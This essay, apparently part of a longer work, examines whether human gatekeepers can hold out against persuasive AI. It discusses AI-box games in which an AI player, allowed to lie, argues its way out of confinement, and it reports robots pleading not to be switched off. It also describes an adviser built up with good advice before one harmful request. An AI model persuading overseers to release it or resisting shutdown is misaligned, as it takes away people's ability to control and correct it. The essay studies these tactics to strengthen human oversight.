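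None of these experiments tested people who had decided beforehand to refuse no matter what the AI said. The closest attempts are games like Yudkowsky's, where the gatekeeper starts out firmly intending to say no.

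## Refusing an argument one cannot answer

In the imagined conversation behind the AI-box games, one speaker suggests keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware and is sure they would never let it out: "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." The other speaker replies that a mind far smarter than a human would make its guard want to say yes. Yudkowsky offered to test this claim by playing the AI himself. The first speaker's plan can fail because people may be unable to keep refusing. Even if they can, they may have no good reason to when they can't find a flaw in the AI's argument.

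### The rules and the results

Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, and agreed to pay Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept it in for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let it out, and he then wrote fuller rules for later games.

Under these rules, the AI player may lie and ignore all ethical constraints, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The AI player decides the result of any test inside the game, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can immediately say that the week has passed. Gatekeepers may not consult anyone, but they may refuse for bad reasons or no reason, step out of character, and settle any dispute about the rules.

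Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a winning argument and deciding it would not have worked on them.

In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, against people who offered thousands of dollars. They seemed curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them. He persuaded the first to release him, failed with the next two and stopped playing, which brought his total to three releases in five games.

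Others have had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes Tuxedage winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, though Tuxedage still expects gatekeepers to win by default. Tuxedage later reported three wins and three losses. One of those wins was as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage was released in two of five games as the AI.

Two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage had each paid $300 to play. One had put the chance of letting the AI out at 2 per cent and the other at less than 1 per cent. Both said afterwards that they had come close to losing, and one thought he would have lost if the rules had not been changed in his favour. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper who had thought losing impossible but released the AI, played by a housemate, after about four hours, with no money at stake.

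Other gatekeepers have never lost. One who replied to that account had won easily in about 2015. Another offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 on refusing any human player, and predicted that nobody would accept. Since only some of the people who were almost certain they would refuse actually did, a gatekeeper's own confidence seems to be a poor guide to the result, much as the psychiatrists' predictions were for Milgram's experiments.

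### Does it follow that a human gate is insecure?

The argument that the games are meant to support has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The gatekeeper is human.
2. Words can change a human's mind.
3. A more capable mind finds such words more often.
4. So a gate that depends on a human is not secure.

The first premise is true of any gate discussed here. The second is true of most people on most subjects, but the argument needs a narrower claim, that some words would move this gatekeeper to do this one thing in the time available. Yudkowsky points out in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that failing to think of a persuasive argument shows only that you haven't found one. That is a good reply to someone who thinks their lack of imagination proves they are safe, but it doesn't show that a persuasive argument exists.

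The third premise depends on the same point. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however clever, because no winning strategy exists. Similarly, there may be no way to persuade a really stubborn gatekeeper. The experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters suggest that it is possible to persuade better than the best humans do, at least with ordinary people and political questions. But the AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

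Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "secure" means. If it means that no one could ever persuade the gatekeeper, a few genuine releases are strong evidence that many confident people are not secure. If it means that the gatekeeper would refuse nearly every time, we need to know how often attempts succeed, and we cannot learn that from the games. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

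The players were not a random sample, since they came largely from a small community that worries about AI and prides itself on following arguments where they lead. This may make them easier to persuade. Yudkowsky replies that he chose people who advocated confining AI and could not imagine giving in, but that describes his early opponents better than the later ones, who held out more often. This difference in results means little because there were so few games and the later ones had much more money at stake.

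Unreported games can also distort the apparent release rate. A gatekeeper who expected to win and did may see nothing worth writing about. One reader who commented on the account of the housemates' game had won as gatekeeper without reporting it. Suppose gatekeepers win 190 of 200 games. If players write up all ten releases but only one refusal in ten, readers will see ten releases and 19 refusals, and a release rate of 5 per cent will look like 34 per cent.

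Secrecy makes this harder to check. Gatekeepers might have taken a bribe to say they had lost, or let the AI out in the hope of making people take AI risk more seriously. One suggestion is for a trusted reader to check the logs and report only whether anything like this happened. Someone read the log of one of Tuxedage's wins and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes fraud less likely, but doesn't show whether the same approach would work on anyone else.

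A more basic objection is that everyone knew there was no dangerous AI. A gatekeeper lost nothing by letting out a housemate, and only $10 by letting out a stranger. Someone who gave in then might be much firmer if lives depended on it. The gatekeeper who let a housemate out replies that the game is also easier than the real task. It lasts two hours rather than an eight-hour shift every day, and the opponent is only human. A real AI could also offer real cures and make real threats, which the rules forbid. The low stakes could make people give in more often than they would in reality, and the easier task could make them give in less often. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

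The rules also let gatekeepers ignore everything the AI player says, so some critics are baffled that any of them released the AI when they could have typed "no" every few minutes. Tuxedage thought ignoring the AI player was against the spirit of the game and required gatekeepers to read and consider what it wrote, so Tuxedage's wins are weak evidence about people who refuse to engage. But Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers who were free to ignore him, so being allowed to ignore an argument is evidently not enough to make people do it.

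Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain they would never give in, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would.

### Knowing that the other side must be wrong

A gatekeeper might try to justify ignoring an argument by saying that its conclusion is false. Suppose the dam operator has just read the gauge and knows the water level is safe. An engineer then calls with figures suggesting it is dangerously high. If the level is safe, any evidence to the contrary is misleading, and people should disregard evidence they know is misleading. So it seems the operator can disregard the engineer and anyone else who says the level is unsafe.

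Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox. Saul Kripke presented it in a 1972 lecture and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Each step looks reasonable, but together they would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all further objections to it.

Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that knowing something requires at least 95 per cent confidence, and the operator is 96 per cent confident that the level is safe. If the engineer's figures should reduce that confidence to 90 per cent, the operator no longer knows that the level is safe, or therefore that the figures are misleading.

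Kripke noticed that this leaves a loophole, because the operator could unplug the phone before the engineer rings, while still knowing that any contrary evidence would be misleading. Beddor therefore distinguishes disregarding evidence from avoiding it. Disregarding evidence you already have is always irrational, because your confidence ought to reflect it. Avoiding evidence is usually irrational too, since the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before a decision never makes the expected result worse.

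Good's proof assumes that people will respond to the evidence correctly. Beddor describes someone who knows they believe too much of what they read on BuzzFeed and is therefore right to avoid it. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, agrees that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic if you expect to handle it badly. A gatekeeper facing a much better arguer has good reason to expect to handle the evidence badly.

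Salow also discusses how evidence reaches us. If you believe a football result you read in a newspaper, and someone then picks out another paper because it disagrees, you can reasonably keep your belief, since some paper was likely to have made a mistake. A persuader likewise chooses arguments because they favour pressing, so hearing a good one may give the gatekeeper very little evidence that pressing is right.

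### How much a convincing case is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how little a skilled persuader's convincing case should change a gatekeeper's judgement. Suppose pressing is right for only 1 per cent of the requests that reach the gatekeeper. A skilled persuader can produce a convincing case 99 per cent of the time when pressing is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. For an honest source, the figures are 99 and 5 per cent. The table shows what happens over 10,000 requests from each source.

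| | Skilled persuader | Honest source |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing cases when pressing is right (100 requests) | 99 | 99 |
| Convincing cases when pressing is wrong (9,900 requests) | 8,910 | 495 |
| Chance that pressing is right, given a convincing case | 99 in 9,009, or about 1.1% | 99 in 594, or about 17% |

Doing the same calculation in odds shows why the results differ so much. Before the gatekeeper hears anything, the odds that pressing is right are 1 to 99. After hearing a convincing case, the gatekeeper multiplies those odds by the probability of hearing such a case if pressing is right, divided by the probability of hearing one if it is wrong. For the persuader, that ratio is 99 divided by 90, or 1.1, which gives odds of 1 to 90. For the honest source, it is 99 divided by 5, or 19.8, which gives odds of 1 to 5.

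A gatekeeper may find two arguments equally convincing and be unable to answer either. If one comes from a persuader, it should hardly change the gatekeeper's mind, because the persuader would probably have produced one just as convincing whether or not its conclusion was true. Refusing is then not dogmatic, because the gatekeeper is responding to all the evidence, including the argument's source.

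The blogger Scott Alexander describes the extreme case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young reader, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's theories of ancient history obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians were almost as convincing, although their theories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that false arguments in this field sounded just as good as true ones, so the fact that an argument sounded convincing was no evidence that it was true. He now accepts what professional archaeologists think, even when he cannot answer their critics. He applies this policy mainly to fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning.

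A gatekeeper cannot easily tell which column of the table applies, because a persuader will try to pass for an honest source. In the experiments with AI persuaders, people barely noticed when a partner made more false claims. The source's motives and past record are therefore a better guide than how honest it sounds.

Facts that the gatekeeper can check independently deserve more weight than the caller's argument. Suppose the dam's gauge reads high on 95 per cent of nights when the sluices should open, and on 2 per cent of other nights. A high reading alone raises the chance that opening them is right from 1 per cent to about 32 per cent. Adding the caller's convincing case raises it only to about 35 per cent. The operator can therefore give the caller's eloquence almost no weight and still check the gauge, provided the caller could not have tampered with it.

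### When the stakes can be any size

Whether the gatekeeper should press depends on the probability that pressing is right and on how much harm each mistake would do. If a wrongful press and a wrongful refusal would be equally harmful, the probability must be above 50 per cent, and it is well below that for both convincing cases. If a wrongful refusal would be ten times as harmful, the probability need only be above one in eleven, about 9 per cent. The honest source's case then justifies pressing, but the persuader's still doesn't.

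This gives the persuader another way to win. At odds of 1 to 90, pressing has the better expected result if a wrongful refusal would be more than 90 times as bad as a wrongful press. The persuader only has to convince the gatekeeper that it would be 100 times as bad.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an extreme case. A mugger with no weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. He values that more than his wallet and hands it over. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

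In Yudkowsky's earlier version, the mugger threatens to harm a vast number of people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of ignoring all threats would deal with that version but not with Bostrom's, where the mugger offers a reward. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible claims that everyday actions have a tiny probability of affecting humanity's long-term future. Such claims are harder to dismiss and closer to what a clever persuader would tell a gatekeeper.

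One response to Pascal's mugging is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise, because a persuader can name any number. But if the stakes rise faster than the scepticism, the mugger's argument still works. Another response is to ignore very small probabilities altogether. This would protect Pascal, but it would also have dam operators ignore floods that may not come in a thousand years, which they need to plan for. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging and has never met anyone who fully lived by its implications. Most people evidently refuse without first working out what is wrong with the argument.

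### Fixed rules and what they cost

A gatekeeper could do the same on purpose, by adopting a rule not to press however good the case for pressing seems. *Ethical Injunctions*, another essay by Yudkowsky, defends rules of this kind. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake. He thinks people's judgement is easily corrupted when they reason that the greater good requires something terrible, and that some actions occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons nobody foresaw.

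Yudkowsky argues that people cannot rely on allowing for these dangers and then doing whatever still seems best, because the allowance would come from the same faulty judgement. He compares this to an AI programmed to shut down if it ever decides to deceive its programmers. If a malfunction led to that decision, letting the AI reconsider whether to shut down would defeat the purpose. For the same reason, people should not wait until they are tempted to break a rule before asking whether they have outgrown it.

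Rules can also have benefits that are invisible in any single case. The LessWrong page *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who keeps confessions secret. Breaking that rule to stop one murder looks worthwhile, but if priests were known to do so, would-be murderers would not confess and priests would have nothing to report. Similarly, if everyone knows that a gatekeeper never presses because of an argument, people have less reason to spend weeks preparing one.

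A fixed rule also rejects true arguments. In the example above, a gatekeeper who always refuses turns away all 100 requests that deserved a yes. Accepting the convincing cases from the skilled persuader would have led to 99 rightful presses and 8,910 wrongful ones. With the honest source, the same 99 rightful presses would have come with 495 wrongful ones. The rule makes much more sense against the skilled persuader than against the honest source, so a rule about a particular source will usually reject fewer true arguments than one that covers every argument from anyone. Such a rule works only if valid requests can reach the gatekeeper in some other way.

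Yudkowsky's essay includes a case in which keeping to a rule may have done too much harm. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink the heavy water it was carrying for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them, believed that they were hiding from the Gestapo and let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably would not have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn Haukelid. He is unsure whether any rule should hold in every situation.

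Alexander also sees a downside for society. People who readily follow arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but only they can discover that something everyone accepts is wrong. A gatekeeper who never follows an unfamiliar argument will not make that discovery, even when the decision depends on it.

### Resolving now to refuse later

Adopting such a rule may be harder than it sounds. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will already be in your account by then.

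The money is harder to earn than it sounds, because tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a strong reason not to. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Beddor concludes more generally that it is irrational to intend to do something if you can know in advance that doing it will be irrational.

Suppose the dam operator resolves at noon to keep the sluices shut that night, no matter what a caller says. But the operator expects that a persuasive enough caller could make refusing seem monstrous. If refusing would be irrational at that point, Beddor's principle implies that the operator cannot rationally resolve at noon to refuse.

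But refusing can be rational even when the operator can't answer the argument. Keeping the sluices shut will probably save the valley, and the operator still has good reason to do so if they remember that this caller can make a convincing case for opening them nine times in ten when that would be wrong. The reason for resolving to refuse then still holds when the time comes to act, unlike the reason for intending to drink the toxin, since drinking it achieves nothing.

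The caller may also talk the operator out of that reason, perhaps by arguing that tonight is the exception. In a variant of the puzzle in Beddor's paper, the billionaire will pay you for actually drinking the toxin, but will first erase your memory of the offer. Drinking it would make you rich, yet Beddor thinks you still cannot rationally intend to, because tomorrow you won't know of any reason to do it. An operator who no longer sees why the rule exists is in a similar position.

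The philosopher David Gauthier held instead that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when you would prefer not to, provided that adopting it was worthwhile and carrying it out still leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. On this view, an operator could rationally keep to the rule even while convinced that tonight is an exception. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that anyone should do what seems worse at the time merely because they planned to.

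In one AI-box game, a player known as SoundLogic let Tuxedage out, but no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over. SoundLogic said the decision had not been purely spur of the moment and was more like a phase. If other gatekeepers who give in are like this, a resolution to refuse would only have to last until the phase had passed, but the gatekeeper would have to keep it while sincerely believing that keeping it was a mistake.

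People who doubt that they could refuse an argument they cannot answer can avoid the conversation, following the reasoning about BuzzFeed, or arrange beforehand that they cannot press the button alone. An operator may be able to leave the phone unanswered, but a guard who must question a captive, or a reviewer who must read an AI system's output before approving its release, has to keep listening or reading.

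## Following a machine's advice, orders and pleas

A reviewer of an AI system's output may approve a recommendation that comes with no argument, because the machine is usually right. Experiments on how readily people defer to machines have had mixed results. In some, people gave up correct judgements because a robot disagreed with them at random. In others, soldiers were warier of a machine than of a human analyst.

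### Too much trust and too little

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's output in favour of human judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement.

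On this account, distrust of a machine led to a wrongful press. If the machine had misidentified an airliner as a fighter, the same distrust might have prevented one. Teaching gatekeepers to doubt machines in general is therefore an unreliable safeguard, because it can also lead them to dismiss a correct warning against pressing.

How much an operator should trust a machine depends on which of them is more accurate. Suppose the dam operator judges the water level correctly 72 per cent of the time, the monitoring software is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the software is right in 0.90 × 0.28, or about 25 per cent, of cases, and only the operator is right in 0.72 × 0.10, or about 7 per cent. So when the two disagree, the software is right 78 per cent of the time, and the operator should usually follow it. If the software were no better than a coin toss,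 it would be right in only 28 per cent of disagreements.

### Advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people took part in simulated drone warfare with a robot adviser, not knowing that its advice was random. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its advice, the participants could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

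The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants changed their answers 67.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

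The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it, and a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed nearly as many answers as a humanoid with gestures and facial expressions. The participants' uncertainty mattered more. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept them. People were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game.

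Participants had some reason to change their answers. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them who had been right. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants may have been deferring to a second opinion rather than to a machine in particular. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

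Kahn and colleagues later did test people in military training. They had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds to look at each one. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

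In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

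Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may have made the cadets more careful, but their comparison with the public cannot establish that. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may have been harder to sway in general. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

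The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that people dismiss good advice much more often than they follow bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 such rounds. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

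Another study found no sign that military trainees paid attention to a machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a mock remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those AI software adds to objects on a screen, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed the trainees' decisions. With so few trainees, the study could have missed a modest effect, but Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to disregard the labels.

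The chance to check the evidence may explain much of the contrast with the drone game. The Australian trainees could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and the cadets could compare wings and tails with a guide, while the drone players had only a fading memory of a symbol. A gatekeeper who can look at independent evidence is better placed to question the machine than one who has only a hunch, regardless of their attitudes to AI.

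The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real targeting system instead of a game. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially clear when many civilians were likely to die, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's summary, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that participants evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully when the system included features explaining them.

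Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and warns against drawing too much from a single study. Officers approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them than when a person did, which shows that people do not automatically approve whatever a computer recommends. They could still trust the machine more than its accuracy warrants, since they could trust both sources too much if both were often wrong. Extra detail that closes the gap by making officers approve more strikes is useful only if it helps them tell good targets from bad ones.

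### Advice on a moral question

A machine might well be better than a person at identifying a target, which is partly a matter of fact. But people also take a machine's advice on whose lives to put first, which is a different kind of decision. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

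At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which millions would die. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. Sacrificing the civilians meant fewer deaths in total. The assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians by sacrificing more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 of those 28 returned to their original choice.

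The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the person did, though there were too few cadets to rule out a moderate difference. Some might have changed their minds without any advice, and the study had no comparison group that simply reconsidered the question. The advice may also have mostly reminded them of something they had not weighed properly. The second change is more worrying for anyone relying on a gatekeeper's moral judgement, because it suggests that the outcome can depend on who speaks last. An opponent who controls the machine could time its recommendation to arrive just before the decision.

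### More requests than anyone can weigh

Machines can produce far more requests than people can, so a gatekeeper may make many more mistakes with a machine even if they trust it no more than a person. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An officer who wrongly approves one target in a hundred would make about one such mistake a year with the analysts and more than 180 with the AI system.

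Shereshevsky worries that destruction could increase even if every strike were lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces leave many targets alone, partly because they cannot find or strike them all. If a machine removes this practical limit, restraint depends more on the people who approve strikes. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky says it is an open question whether armies without such systems would destroy less.

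People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, face a milder form of the same problem. An agent may ask for permission to delete a file, run a command or send an email, and its user becomes the gatekeeper for dozens of small actions. Users can become less careful when an agent consistently performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

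The share of requests that users approve does not show whether the users are checking them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do damage. A user who approves everything without reading it approves 100 per cent of the requests, and a user who rejects only the 10 harmful ones approves 99 per cent. To tell careful users from careless ones, a tester would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many the users approved.

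### Learning when to stop trusting

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people grow wary of a consistently wrong AI adviser only if someone tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the researchers instructed the AI to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer.

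The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. In one pair of experiments, this was a question they had been very unsure about. In another experiment, it was one they had answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence, so anyone who followed the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Fifth question | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
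|---|---|---|
| Unsure; learned the right answer after each chat | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure; never learned the right answers | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct; learned the right answer after each chat | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct; never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four pieces of bad advice did not reduce the AI's influence. Nearly half (48 per cent) of the people who had received only wrong advice then let the AI talk them out of something they knew. The gap between 48 and 38 per cent could be chance, so there is no reason to think that bad advice made the AI more persuasive. In the experiment with unsure participants and no feedback, people rated the AI that had always been wrong as mistaken somewhat more often than the one that had always been right, but they followed both equally.

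Trust in the AI was high from the first conversation and fell only when people learned that it had been wrong. These results suggest that staff may never be cautious about a new system unless somebody shows them its mistakes. Many workplaces assume that staff will be cautious until the system has proved itself.

Feedback protects people from a machine that is usually wrong, but it also makes them easier to mislead when a machine that has been right starts giving bad advice. Among people who had been sure of a correct answer, those who had just seen the AI proved right four times were the most likely to abandon that answer, and 67 per cent did so. They had good grounds for trusting it. Someone who controlled a gatekeeper's AI adviser could exploit such trust by having the AI give excellent advice for months before the one request that mattered.

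Even people who knew that the AI had often been wrong could not tell why. They thought accidental errors were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them. The difference matters to a gatekeeper because an adviser that makes random mistakes will sometimes err towards caution, while a hostile one will give wrong advice when it most helps whoever controls the adviser.

Jones and colleagues also compared an AI with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. Across all conversations, participants agreed with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent. On the last question, they agreed 90 per cent of the time with an AI that had a perfect record and 55 per cent with one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers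 had not told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those with an AI guessed correctly. Perhaps people expect a machine to keep performing as it has before. The human advisers may also have gained less from being right because they often could not explain why their answer was correct.

The students answered quiz questions with nothing at stake, and the AI was trying to persuade them, which most decision-support systems are not built to do. Gatekeepers may still have less chance to learn than the students did. A missile crew may serve for years without handling a real launch order, and an officer who approves strikes may learn only much later, or never, who was in the building. An employer can supply some of the missing feedback by running drills with known answers and telling staff afterwards how they and the machine each did.

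### Orders from robots

Research on whether people obey orders from machines is older and patchier than research on advice, which leaves the decision with the gatekeeper. In a 2013 experiment by Derek Cormier and colleagues, people had to keep working on a tedious computer task. They protested significantly more when a robot ran the session than when a person did, according to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025). This suggests that the robot had less authority than the person, although people who protest may still obey, as many of Milgram's participants did.

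In an experiment published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people to a meeting room, and guided half of them badly. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, even those who had just seen it make mistakes. They may have assumed that a robot with an emergency sign would be more reliable in a fire than at finding a meeting room, or that the building's managers had put it there to guide evacuations. People hurrying to escape also have little time to judge whether to trust a guide.

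Other studies that McClurg reviews had mixed results. In one, people were more likely to comply with a robot that they thought had more authority than the experimenter. In another, they were more likely to comply with a robot that did not act as an authority. In a third, people worked in a team with a human and a robot, and gave more weight to whichever of the two was in charge. People were also less likely to comply when a robot tried to punish them, and may not accept that a robot has any right to punish them.

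None of these robots ordered anyone to do serious harm, so the studies cannot show how Milgram's experiment would have gone with a machine giving the orders. A machine could repeat "Please continue" as calmly and as often as Milgram's experimenter did. But participants who went on because they found it hard to disappoint the person in the room might find it easier to refuse a robot.

### Pleas from robots

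Machines can also plead with people. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot immediately said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and told them it was scared.

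Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched it off anyway took about ten seconds, twice as long as people who had heard no plea. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong.

A person who controls an off switch is also a gatekeeper, and leaving a dangerous machine on is a wrongful refusal. A plea that stops three people in ten would seriously weaken this safeguard, but the participants had no reason to switch the robot off and had been told that the choice was theirs. Someone who knew that the machine was causing harm would probably hesitate less.

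Earlier experiments described by Horstmann and colleagues suggest that human orders can overcome sympathy for a robot. When Christoph Bartneck's team repeated one of Milgram's experiments with a robot as the learner, every participant went up to the highest voltage, although many felt uneasy. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A plea may therefore work best on a gatekeeper who is alone and has been told to use their own judgement. The arrangements that look safest often leave gatekeepers in that position. Instructions that state when they must switch the machine off, whatever it says, would give them a reason to refuse the plea.

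### Authority or only credibility

People may follow a machine because it has credibility, meaning they think its output is likely to be correct, or because it has authority, meaning they follow its instructions even when they have no view on whether those are correct. The two can look the same to an observer. Evidence that the machine is often wrong should weaken its credibility but won't necessarily weaken its authority.

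Most of the evidence suggests that people follow a machine's advice because they find it credible. In the drone experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. West Point cadets listened more to an adviser that had supposedly been thoroughly tested. In one version of the quiz experiment, Jones and colleagues removed the conversation and displayed only the AI's recommended answer. Among people who had learned that its previous four answers were wrong, only 6 per cent gave up a correct answer, which was not reliably more than chance. More of them would have followed the AI if they had been deferring to its authority.

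*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared how much other people and an AI influence moral judgement. Participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas aloud and then recorded their answers privately. Some were on a video call with six actors, four of whom spoke first and gave identical answers that conflicted with common moral views. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, which either gave only its answers or added a sentence or two of reasons. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, while the one that gave only answers had much less effect.

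People's spoken answers differed from their written ones 56 per cent of the time in the group with the actors, but only 2.6 per cent of the time with the AI that gave reasons. They seem to have gone along with the actors in public while privately disagreeing, but to have accepted the AI's reasoning. One participant who had heard the AI's answers without reasons asked "what is AI going to do to me?" and pointed out that a crowd might judge you. The groups had only about 40 people each, and people wrote their answers in the same session, so the study cannot show whether the change lasted. If the pattern holds, a secret ballot could protect a panel of gatekeepers from pressure by their colleagues, but it would not help if a machine had already convinced them.

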